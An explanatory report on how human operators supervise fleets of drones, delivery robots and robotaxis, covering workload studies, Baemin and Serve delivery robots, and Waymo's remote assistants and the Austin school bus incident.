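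The robots' software identified objects from the printed codes, so the operator also didn't have to study camera pictures, a task that takes up much of a remote operator's attention in other settings. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could carry only limited data. Someone helping a delivery robot past an unfamiliar obstacle usually has to look at the obstacle, and can't look through 100 cameras at once.

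Adams and colleagues did not have the operators repeat a mission with fewer robots, so the trial can't show whether a smaller swarm would have done nearly as well. Adams described the work as a first step toward the data needed for large fleets of delivery drones. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, she said it was not "a final solution that shows everything is OK."

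### When there is too little to do

If engineers had fixed the network and the drones, the operators would have had much less to do. This could have led to underload, because people find it hard to keep watching a system when they rarely have to act. The trial recorded no underload, but it was a poor test for it because faults kept the operators busy, and adding an average value for vision to every workload score made very low scores less likely.

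Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied underload directly in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. People supervised simulated drones for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, and generally found it harder to stay focused as the session went on.

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that each person in the experiment had four drones, which searched for targets that the person then had to label as friendly or hostile. The researchers filmed the participants and noted when they turned away from the screen to check their phones, read or get a snack. The task needed human input only 5 percent of the time, but most people kept themselves busy with it 11 percent of the time.

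Distraction did little harm to the best scores. The top performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. The runner-up turned back to the drones often enough to help when needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. That may be true of slow, predictable work, but a four-hour session with input every 10 to 30 minutes requires only about 8 to 24 inputs, so a lapse has few chances to matter, and operators only lost points for missing a target. The result is weak evidence of how well an operator would handle a once-a-month emergency that requires a response within seconds.

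MIT News also suggests that distractions may help keep operators alert. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers observed who got distracted rather than assigning people to be distracted. People who were good at the task may have been able to get distracted more without doing worse. Extra activity can also do harm, as it did when operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment got absorbed in adjusting the schedule.

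Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested a remedy for boredom in a follow-up study, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but may not suit people who could stay focused. A company that gives everyone the same alerts could therefore make its most attentive operators perform worse.

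A robot can also send an alert when it detects its own problem. In simulated search-and-rescue experiments that Sycara and Lewis describe, operators did better when robots reported that they needed help. They did better with a display that listed all the requests than with one that showed them one at a time. Such reports let an operator stop watching every robot continuously, but they only help with problems a robot can detect.

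### Attention and drone displays in 2026

An operator's workload can also change abruptly when robots join or leave the group. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to report its color and rate their own workload.

When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same. After a small increase, they tended to rate it lower. Hunt and colleagues interpret this to mean that workload lingers after a harder clip and that increasing the number gradually helps. But people may just have given a rating close to their last one, which would produce the same pattern.

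The results for larger changes are more useful because they measure accuracy rather than ratings. When the number rose by eight or more drones, people identified the missing drone's color less accurately than when the number hadn't changed. This is a reason to add robots to an operator's group a few at a time, although watching short clips is much simpler than running a fleet. The researchers note that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

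People also differ in what catches their attention. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes while they watched six video feeds from two robots. Software then replayed moments when each person had looked from one feed to another and prompted them to explain why. Some patterns were common to several people, while others varied. Designers could use such a record to keep one robot's routine work from distracting a supervisor from another robot's risky work. So far the method has been tried with only two robots, and eye movements alone can't explain why someone looked away.

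*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a display much like the one at Fort Campbell. Using a headset that showed a miniature city, six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew by themselves, but the pilots could change their routes or fly one by hand. During each seven-minute mission, the researchers paused the simulation three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The table gives the average results, with team totals calculated from the figures per drone.

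| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the team | 198 | 382 | 482 |

With 10 drones instead of 5, the team inspected almost twice as much, but the pilots knew much less about the state of their drones. A company that looked only at output might not notice that its operators were losing track of the drones. There were only six pilots, so the small differences between the results for 10 and 15 drones mean little.

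Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones because some of them were running out of points to inspect. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, and the larger team covered about 90 percent of them. The lower output therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pilots had reached their limit.

The pilots intervened more often to improve the inspection when they had five drones. With 15, they mostly left the drones alone and responded to problems. One licensed pilot said five would be comfortable in the real world and ten "pushing it," but 15 was only for a simulator.

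Two of the pilots asked for controls that would let them manage drones in groups, such as all those inspecting the same building. Grouping would reduce the work of assigning tasks, as it did at Fort Campbell, but not the number of drones that lost their satellite positioning, which in this simulation rose in proportion to fleet size. A pilot could still fly only one of those drones by hand at a time.

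## Delivery robots in Seoul and the cost of human help

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, uses wheeled robots to deliver groceries in the Gangnam district of Seoul. In December 2026 the company announced that one operator could oversee more than 20 of them, compared with two or three when the service began. That is far more than most people managed in the laboratory experiments on fan-out, and these robots serve paying customers on public streets. But the robots spend most of their time standing still, and people other than the operator also help with deliveries.

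### One operator for the whole fleet

The service started in February 2025 with four robots at one Baemin store. The table gives the company's figures for launch and December 2026, as reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026).

| | Launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | more than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | about 2.5 km |
| Distance driven autonomously per month | 56 km | more than 7,000 km |
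| Interventions per delivery (launch = 1) | 1 | about 1/8 |
| Robots per operator | 2 or 3 | more than 20 |

At first, each operator had to watch two or three robots on a screen constantly. By April 2026, each handled ten or more, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차* (Byun, 2026). Woowa Brothers had changed its monitoring system so that operators get a specific task when a robot needs help and don't have to watch the others. The robots also collect data on their daily trips, which the company uses to update their maps with construction work and other changes.

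Byun says the fleet has 20 robots, so an operator who can handle "more than 20" is looking after all of them. Woowa Brothers has therefore had little chance to test whether one person could handle 40.

Supervising 20 robots is also less work than it sounds. Twenty robots that work 14 hours a day for 30 days are in service for 8,400 robot-hours. If they drive 7,000 kilometers in that time, each covers an average of 0.83 kilometers an hour. Assuming they drive at about 5 kilometers an hour, each robot moves for about ten minutes of every hour, and on average three or four of the 20 are moving at once. The others are charging, waiting for orders, or standing at crossings and outside customers' buildings. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, people did best with four to six robots that had work to do throughout, so the result from Seoul is closer to theirs than it first appears.

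### What 99.2 percent can hide

The robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. At 7,000 kilometers a month, the remaining 0.8 percent is about 56 kilometers, as far as the whole fleet drove in a month at launch.

How much work this involves depends on how far a robot travels during each intervention. An operator might steer it 2 meters around a parked scooter or 50 meters through a construction site. The table shows how often operators would step in if they covered the 56 kilometers in short, medium or long interventions.

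| Average distance per intervention | Interventions per month | One intervention every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 28,000 | 54 seconds |
| 10 m | 5,600 | 4.5 minutes |
| 50 m | 1,120 | 22.5 minutes |

All three are consistent with 99.2 percent. Interventions every 54 seconds are unlikely, because a single operator could hardly keep up, but the percentage doesn't help to choose between the other two.

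Some interventions do not require the operator to drive the robot. If a robot waits at the curb until an operator approves the crossing and then drives across by itself, a company could count the whole distance across as autonomous. Neither Lee nor Byun explains how Woowa Brothers counts such approvals.

Measuring autonomy by share of distance also gives the most weight to the easiest driving, as it did for the car that crossed the United States about 98 percent autonomously. Rojas reports that delivery robots need most of their interventions at crossings, construction zones and sudden obstacles. To show how safe its robots are, a company could publish the share of crossings they complete without help.

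Remote staff probably don't steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk, although the headline of Rojas's article says they do. If a crossing is 15 meters long, the company's figure of 56 kilometers a month allows for about 3,700 steered crossings, or one for every 1.9 kilometers the robots drive. Robots in a dense part of Seoul almost certainly cross roads more often than that.

Although interventions per delivery fell to an eighth of their earlier level, total interventions rose about 13-fold because the number of deliveries grew so much. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the monthly distance rose 125-fold and the average distance per order rose by 17 percent, which implies roughly 107 times as many deliveries. Yet the original four robots needed two operators, and 20 robots now need one. The original operators must have spent most of their time watching robots that didn't need help.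 Most of the saving in labor therefore probably came from ending the constant watching, which the company could do only once it trusted the robots to call for help.

### What an operator costs per robot

The operator's cost per robot-hour is the hourly wage divided by the number of robots. The table uses an invented wage of $15 an hour. The cost per delivery is also based on an assumed 2 kilometers of driving per order, which at the Seoul fleet's current rate means ten deliveries in 24 hours of service.

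| Robots per operator | Operator cost per robot-hour | Operator cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $36.00 |
| 3 | $5.00 | $12.00 |
| 20 | $0.75 | $1.80 |
| 100 | $0.15 | $0.36 |

With three robots per operator, supervision alone could cost more than many customers would pay for delivery. Increasing the number to 20 cuts that cost to less than a sixth, saving $10.20 per delivery. Going from 20 to 100 saves only another $1.44 and leaves the operator a fifth as much time for each robot. A company therefore has a much stronger financial reason to reach 20 robots per operator than to go far beyond it.

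Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa Brothers' robotics lab, told Jeon (2026) in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화* that he expects the service to be profitable once 2,000 to 3,000 robots are running nationwide. If each operator supervised 20 robots, that fleet would need 100 to 150 operators on duty at once. At three robots per operator, it would need about 670 to 1,000. Kim described the current work as a fight to reduce the last 1 percent of driving that the robots can't do alone.

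### What operators do and find hard

For *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), researchers at the University of Haifa and Australia's national science agency interviewed people who work on delivery robots and remote operation in five countries. At many of the companies, operators monitor several robots through video and readings such as speed, location and battery level. When a robot needs help, they try remote assistance before driving it themselves. The simplest form is a "go" command to a robot that has stopped for approval. Operators can also click a destination on a map or draw a path for the robot to follow.

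If that doesn't work, the operator takes over the driving, often with a keyboard or a game controller. One interviewee said that companies try to fit as few sensors as possible and won't pay for low-latency video just for these cases. This saves money on every robot, but an operator may have to drive with delayed video in the situations that the software and remote assistance couldn't solve.

Operators also find it hard to switch between robots. One interviewee said that taking control of a robot "doesn't mean I understand the situation." Another pointed out that there is no continuity from one robot to the next, so the operator has to work out each situation from scratch. A system like the one in Seoul probably makes this harder, because it calls operators only when a robot needs them, and they haven't seen how it got stuck.

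The person who described operators clicking on a map also said that a good driver with a good interface could work for 12 hours, but that a poor interface and a slow connection would exhaust the driver after four. This is one person's impression, and nobody measured how well the drivers performed in the twelfth hour.

Much of the work involves the public. People have put traffic cones in front of robots to see whether they would stop, pushed robots over, and put buckets over their cameras. Operators can speak through the robot and ask people to move or to set it back on its wheels. One interviewee described a different problem, with drivers at crossings. The robot signals with its lights that it is about to cross, but a few seconds pass before it moves. By then the driver may have decided to go first, and both start at once.

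Some companies split the work among an observer who can only watch, an operator who can act, and a shift manager. In others, one person does everything. Splitting the work lets each person concentrate on one task, but a problem may have to pass through several people before anyone acts on it. One interviewee estimated that companies usually had about three robots per operator and that Starship had about seven. Another said that until recently his company had assigned one operator to each robot. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, but they suggest that 20 robots per operator is unusually high.

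When a robot tips over or its battery runs out, the operator sends a field team. Operators are supposed to work through a checklist first, but one interviewee said that many got frustrated and called a technician too soon. Calling a technician frees the operator to deal with other robots, so it can raise the number of robots per operator while making the whole service more expensive.

### The people beside the robots

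South Korea once allowed outdoor delivery robots to operate only under an exemption from existing law, and one of its conditions was that a person accompany each robot. Lee Junhyung's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations* reports that this made it difficult for companies to put more robots on the streets and collect data. In June 2022, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo visited a robot company in Seoul and promised to relax the rules. The industry ministry later announced, after consulting the police, that it would drop the condition. A company whose robots could operate fully by remote control could then name one remote manager as the person responsible for several robots.

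The old rule made little commercial sense, because a person who has to walk beside a robot could carry the groceries instead. At the example wage, an attendant adds $15 per robot-hour, 20 times as much as an operator who supervises 20 robots. But an attendant can do things an operator cannot, such as dragging a stalled robot off a railroad track.

People still walked with the robots after the requirement ended. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks observing delivery robots in two Seoul districts with government-backed trials. Field operators in casual clothes and face masks quietly followed robots that the public thought were working alone. They carried controllers and phones, adjusted routes and speeds, and fixed faults. In the morning they drove the robots manually to their waiting places. When a customer came to collect an order, the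 operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer had trouble. One building manager thought that a young man following a robot meant it was a test day, so the robots probably made some trips without a follower.

Café and restaurant staff took on work too. Human couriers come in to pick up orders, but staff had to carry food outside and load it into the robots. They also had to check a separate app for robot orders and split large orders between several robots. If they took too long to open a robot's lid, the app kept beeping and they got an automated phone call. Some owners turned off robot orders at lunchtime because they were too busy.

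People on the sidewalk also usually moved out of the way when a robot honked or played a message asking to pass. One robot honked repeatedly at someone handing out leaflets but drove silently around a barking dog. Cheon and Shin call the expectation that people will give way "robot privilege." It makes it easier for the robots to get through but is harder on people who can't hear the message or step aside quickly.

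Cheon and Shin did not measure how many minutes of human work went into each delivery, so their study can't show whether the robots saved labor overall. They studied public showcases, where companies had an extra reason to hide breakdowns. Baemin's robots carry groceries from the company's own store, so they don't give restaurant staff extra work. Kim told Jeon that Woowa Brothers was still checking whether restaurant deliveries would add work, and that a service that gave shop owners new work would be hard to call a good one. Customers already do part of the courier's job by coming down to the ground floor. Almost 60 percent collect their order within a minute, but Kim said having to go downstairs puts some people off.

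Even a few field workers can cost more than the operators. If a company employs one field worker for every ten robots at the same $15 an hour, field work adds $1.50 per robot-hour, twice the $0.75 for an operator with 20 robots. The number of robots per operator is therefore a poor guide to the cost of human help unless the company also reports how many other people it employs to keep the robots running.

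### Limits on weight and speed

A speed limit reduces the harm a robot can do even if its software misjudges a situation and no operator is watching. The certification standards of South Korea's Intelligent Robots Act limit outdoor robots over 100 kilograms to 10 kilometers an hour. The model Baemin had used since February 2025 exceeded that weight. In August 2026 the company introduced a model that is 8 percent lighter, which puts it under 100 kilograms, and can travel at 15 kilometers an hour, according to Ko (2026), in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*.

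This kind of limit is simple enough for an inspector to check by weighing the robot and measuring its speed, without understanding how it recognizes pedestrians.

A robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 100-kilogram robot has about 386 joules at 10 kilometers an hour, as much as if it had fallen 39 centimeters, and 868 joules at 15 kilometers an hour, as much as if it had fallen 88 centimeters. Raising the speed by half therefore multiplies the energy by two and a quarter. The new robot is 8 percent lighter, which offsets little of this increase, so at top speed it has about twice the energy of the old one.

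A pedestrian may absorb only part of that energy. If the robot hits a 70-kilogram person who is free to move, and the two continue together, the impact absorbs about 159 joules at the lower speed and 357 at the higher one, and leaves the person moving at 5.9 or 8.8 kilometers an hour. If the person is pinned against a wall, the impact absorbs nearly all of the robot's energy. Injury also depends on the person's age, which part of the body the robot hits, and whether the person falls. The new robot's foam-plastic shell may soften the blow. These figures therefore can't predict an injury, but they show that a collision at 15 kilometers an hour is considerably more dangerous than one at the lower speed.

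Speed also makes a collision harder to avoid. A robot with the same brakes and delay as the one in the lamppost example needs 2.8 meters to stop from 10 kilometers an hour and 5.6 meters from 15.

Raising a robot's steady speed from 10 to 15 kilometers an hour cuts a 1.5-kilometer trip from nine minutes to six, while Ko gives an average of 25 minutes per delivery. The real saving is probably smaller, because robots have to slow down for people and wait at crossings. On a crowded sidewalk, a company could keep to the lower limit and lose very little time.

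The new model also makes it harder to tell how much the improved supervision helped. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17 percent, even though the robots traveled farther per order. Woowa Brothers credited its new monitoring system, but the faster robots entered service during the same period and may explain some of the drop.

### Serve Robotics in the United States

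Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, operates at a much larger scale. The company reports that it has deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States and supports delivery for more than 3,600 restaurants. Its robots mostly navigate by themselves at walking speed, and trained remote operators can step in.

In December 2026 the company announced new navigation software, which replaces hand-written rules with a single system that learned to steer from lidar and camera data. Rojas reports that in the early rollout, supervisor interventions fell by a third and the robots moved more than 50 percent faster in difficult, crowded places.

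The effect on staffing depends on whether Serve counts interventions per kilometer or per hour, and Rojas doesn't give the unit or the starting number. Suppose a robot in a crowded area used to travel 2 kilometers an hour and needed help three times per kilometer, or six times an hour. If it now travels 3 kilometers an hour and needs help twice per kilometer, it still needs help six times an hour. It finishes its deliveries sooner, but an operator can't supervise more robots than before. If Serve counts interventions per hour, the same one-third drop would reduce them from six to four an hour, and an operator could supervise about 50% more robots.

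The figures from Seoul and the United States are therefore hard to compare. Baemin's interventions fell by about seven-eighths per delivery over almost two years, beginning when the service was new and had four robots. Serve's interventions fell by a third after one change to software that already ran a large fleet. Neither company's figures include its starting number of interventions, so Serve's robots could still need less help than Baemin's.

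Fewer interventions can also mean that nobody noticed a problem. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. According to Rojas, the company said no operator had been controlling the robot and that a safety system meant to predict people's movements and give way had instead put it in the man's path. Software may not detect that it has made this mistake, and then it won't call an operator.

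## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on its cars to detect when they need help. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent a remote assistant a question about the bus's signals. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus.

### How a car asks for help

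Companies disagree about what the assistant's job resembles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise ordinary truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants don't monitor any car. They wait in a pool, answer a question from one car, and return to the pool.

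The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, such as when cones may or may not close a lane. It may do so even if the car could safely continue without an answer. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, the system then finds a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The assistant looks at the car's camera images and replies, on average within seconds of the request. The car resolves the vast majority of questions before the assistant answers.

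When an answer arrives, the software can follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Half of its assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 for the Philippine centers. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo needed roughly one trained assistant for every ten cars.

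The figure of 43 includes parked cars. Waymo's fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a moving car averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars were moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant.

The workload from those cars depends on how often they request help, which Waymo doesn't disclose. The table shows three possible rates, assuming each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time.

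| One request every | Requests per assistant | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | one every 53 seconds | 57% |
| 50 miles | one every 9 minutes | 6% |
| 500 miles | one every 88 minutes | 0.6% |

All three rates are consistent with the same ratio of cars to assistants. At the highest rate, an assistant would struggle whenever traffic peaked. At the lowest, the main difficulty would be staying alert, as it was in the four-hour experiment with simulated drones.

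Cruise was more open about its rates after its crash in October 2023. The next month, The New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the mileage figure counted requests, many of which the cars resolved before anyone looked at them. He said cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Cruise told CNBC it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At those rates and staffing levels, assistants would have been busy 30 to 80 percent of the time.

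If Waymo's cars needed help as often as Cruise's did, an assistant with 23 moving cars would be busy 46 to 92 percent of the time. That load is heavy but possible, so Waymo's higher ratio of cars to assistants doesn't prove that its cars need less help than Cruise's. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service on September 1, up from six cities in February, and noted that the company keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, described 2,895 cars as nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. A headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions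 reported plans for 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 assistants on duty at February's ratio. The number could be lower if the software keeps improving, or higher for a while if new cities bring unfamiliar situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared to handle.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

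Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3, 2026, to ask how their remote assistance works. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo argued that the number of requests is "not material" because the cars resolve most of them alone. This objection is fair, since a request that the car resolves itself may not affect its driving. But Markey also asked what proportion of requests led to a person changing the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too, as a trade secret.

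Motional reported what share of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but not how often those interactions occurred. The share fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent by 2026. That could mean that the total fell by almost nine-tenths while the number of other requests stayed the same, or that other requests rose more than ninefold while the total stayed the same.

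The companies were somewhat more open about latency. The table gives the one-way figures from Markey's report.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centers | 150 ms | not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | not given |
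| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 meters in that time. But latency matters much less when a car is stationary and waiting for advice. Using an assistant in the Philippines instead of the United States adds about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that already takes seconds.

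It matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure. As a last resort, Tesla's assistants may take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles per hour or less and drive it at up to 10. Tesla argues that this lets them move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a much more limited tool, which can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

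Working conditions also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's assistants work for less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard covers remote assistance, although lawmakers have proposed rules for it.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate vehicles, published a preliminary account of the Austin incident in March. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. Only lane markings separated the two directions of traffic, and Texas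 law required drivers in both directions to stop.

The Waymo car, traveling east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No." The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

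Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings. They reported the remote assistant's wrong answer but have not determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

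Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked an American driver's license or saw an outdated picture because of latency. Neither seems likely. Only Waymo's overseas assistants hold foreign licenses, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of 150 milliseconds can't explain missing signals that were active before the car sent its request and still active when it drove off.

### Why the car accepted the answer

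The companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office concluded that this incident casts doubt on the promise. The promise may hold only when the software can detect the danger itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, so the software can refuse. In Austin, the assistant answered a factual question that the software had asked because it was unsure. The road ahead was presumably clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong.

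Drivers have to stop for a school bus even when they can see no child in the road, because a child may step out too late for them to brake. A car that waits until it detects a child may therefore be unable to stop in time.

The software could still have weighed the assistant's answer against its other evidence instead of treating it as final. Suppose the cars make 1,000 stops like this one, and the bus's signals are active at 900 of them. If assistants wrongly answer "No" at 5 percent of those 900 stops and correctly answer "No" at 95 percent of the other 100, the cars receive 45 wrong "No" answers and 95 right ones. Almost a third of the "No" answers are then wrong. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published the probability its software assigned to the signals being active. But an assistant who is right 95 percent of the time isn't reliable enough to send a car forward when the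 software already has strong evidence that the signals are active.

The question was also easy to get wrong. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean either that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The assistant came from the pool and hadn't watched the car approach, and may have seen other traffic passing the bus without stopping. The NTSB's account doesn't include what was on the assistant's screen or how long they looked at it.

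Waymo could make an assistant's wrong answer less harmful by letting a "Yes" keep the car stopped but not letting a "No" release it. The car would move only once its own sensors showed that the stop arms had folded in or the bus had driven off. In most cases, it would wait only as long as children take to board. If the software mistook an ordinary parked bus for one with active signals, the car could get stuck, so a second assistant would need the power to release it after a longer look. Two people with the same video and the same question can make the same mistake, so the second should get a different question, such as whether the stop arms are visible.

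### People who answer rare questions

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general form of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay largely about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who therefore get harder problems and less practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in operator training.

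Waymo's assistants never have to watch an uneventful screen for hours in case a car goes wrong, which removes one of the difficulties Bainbridge described. They still get the questions that are hard to automate. If the software improves at recognizing school buses, a larger share of the buses referred to the assistants will be confusing ones. The assistants also get limited feedback from ordinary work, because the car has usually moved on before they answer.

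People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling luggage inspection. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. An assistant's task is easier in one respect, because the assistant knows from the car's question what to look for. Whether the effect applied in Austin depends on how often the right answer to that question is "Yes," which only Waymo knows. If most of the buses that assistants see are parked or have their lights off, they may come to expect a "No."

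Waymo could test this by mixing recorded school bus stops with known answers into the assistants' ordinary work. Assistants would then see such stops more often, and Waymo could measure how often they answer wrongly. The company already uses recorded events in training, retrains assistants every six months and reviews samples of their work. After a mistake, it suspends an assistant's certification until they have had more training. But it measures assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to answer "No" quickly when a few more seconds of video would have shown the right answer.

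An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the program in 2025 and found that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance. The audit covered procedures, so it doesn't show how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the incident, at first for a different reason. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a rule for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when some cars stopped for a school bus, the software classified them as blocking it and moved them out of its way.

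On November 17, Waymo finished installing a fix on 3,067 vehicles so that moving out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying stopped. That part of the fix may have worked, because on January 12 the car stayed stopped until the assistant answered. However, the cars could still move off if an assistant gave them permission.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were traveling to and from school. In late November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied, citing 19 documented incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, a district official told The Texas Tribune (2026). The official said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning." By mid-January, the district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless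 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Pausing the cars at school times would have been a simple operating limit that worked whatever the cause of the violations. Stopping for two hours each morning and two each afternoon on 180 school days would have taken the Austin cars off the road for about 8 percent of the year, although those are busy hours. Koopman points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or routed the cars away from school buses, whose positions are available in online tracking apps.

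In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, and it later worked with the district to test how their stop-arm lights appear in different conditions. The violations continued for a time. Talk1370 reported that the NTSB had added a March 25 incident to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential. The total is probably well above the Austin district's count, since the district recorded only five more incidents between its November letter and mid-January. NHTSA hasn't established what caused the later incidents, so it isn't clear how many followed a wrong answer from an assistant.

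Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone sees it or a camera records it. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. Human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin records, but they also far outnumber Waymo's cars. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars passed school buses at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers.

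### The case for keeping assistants

When its software was unsure, a car without an assistant could wait or act on its own best guess. Waiting would have been right in Austin, but it would block the road if the bus had broken down. Guessing can also go wrong, as it did when cars running the September software misjudged school buses with no human involved.

After a crash, people also do things the car can't do well by itself. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. After the Cruise crash, a bystander alerted the emergency services.

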